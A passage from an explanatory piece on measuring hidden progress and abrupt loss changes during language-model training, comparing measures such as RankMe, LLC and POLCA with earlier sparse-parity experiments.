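An abrupt change along one direction isn't necessarily a new ability. If movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 1 and movement in another raises it by 0.9, the loss falls by only 0.1. The 97% figure is also the best result from many groups, some of which would look uniform by luck.

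The method can't currently forecast jumps because it uses data from the whole training run. It takes directions from checkpoints throughout the run, discards those along which the loss rose overall, and groups tokens by their complete curves. It could still suggest which abilities are worth defining as events to forecast in the next run.

### Which measures come from the parity work?

Most of these measures share the idea of hidden progress with the parity experiments but have a different origin:

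| Measure | Origin | Connection with parities |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | Research on induction heads | Like the weights on relevant bits, it tracks a known part of the solution |
| RankMe | Evaluation of pretrained representations | Only the general idea |
| LLC | Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics | Hoogland and colleagues offer it as an alternative to the measures of Barak and colleagues |
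| POLCA | Loss change allocation, which assigns changes in loss to individual weights | Kangaslahti and colleagues cite the staircase work as evidence that some breakthroughs depend on earlier ones |

The closest direct link is the linked-parity task of Baherwani and colleagues.

Of the parity measures, the largest weight movement would be the easiest to apply to language models, since it needs no knowledge of the solution. Howe did not score it in the language-model runs. A language model's weights move a lot as it learns common words and phrases, so the measure would need a control run that learns everything except the ability being studied. Howe's networks trained without repetitions are such a control, much as random labels were for parity. All the runs fitted on a single consumer graphics card.
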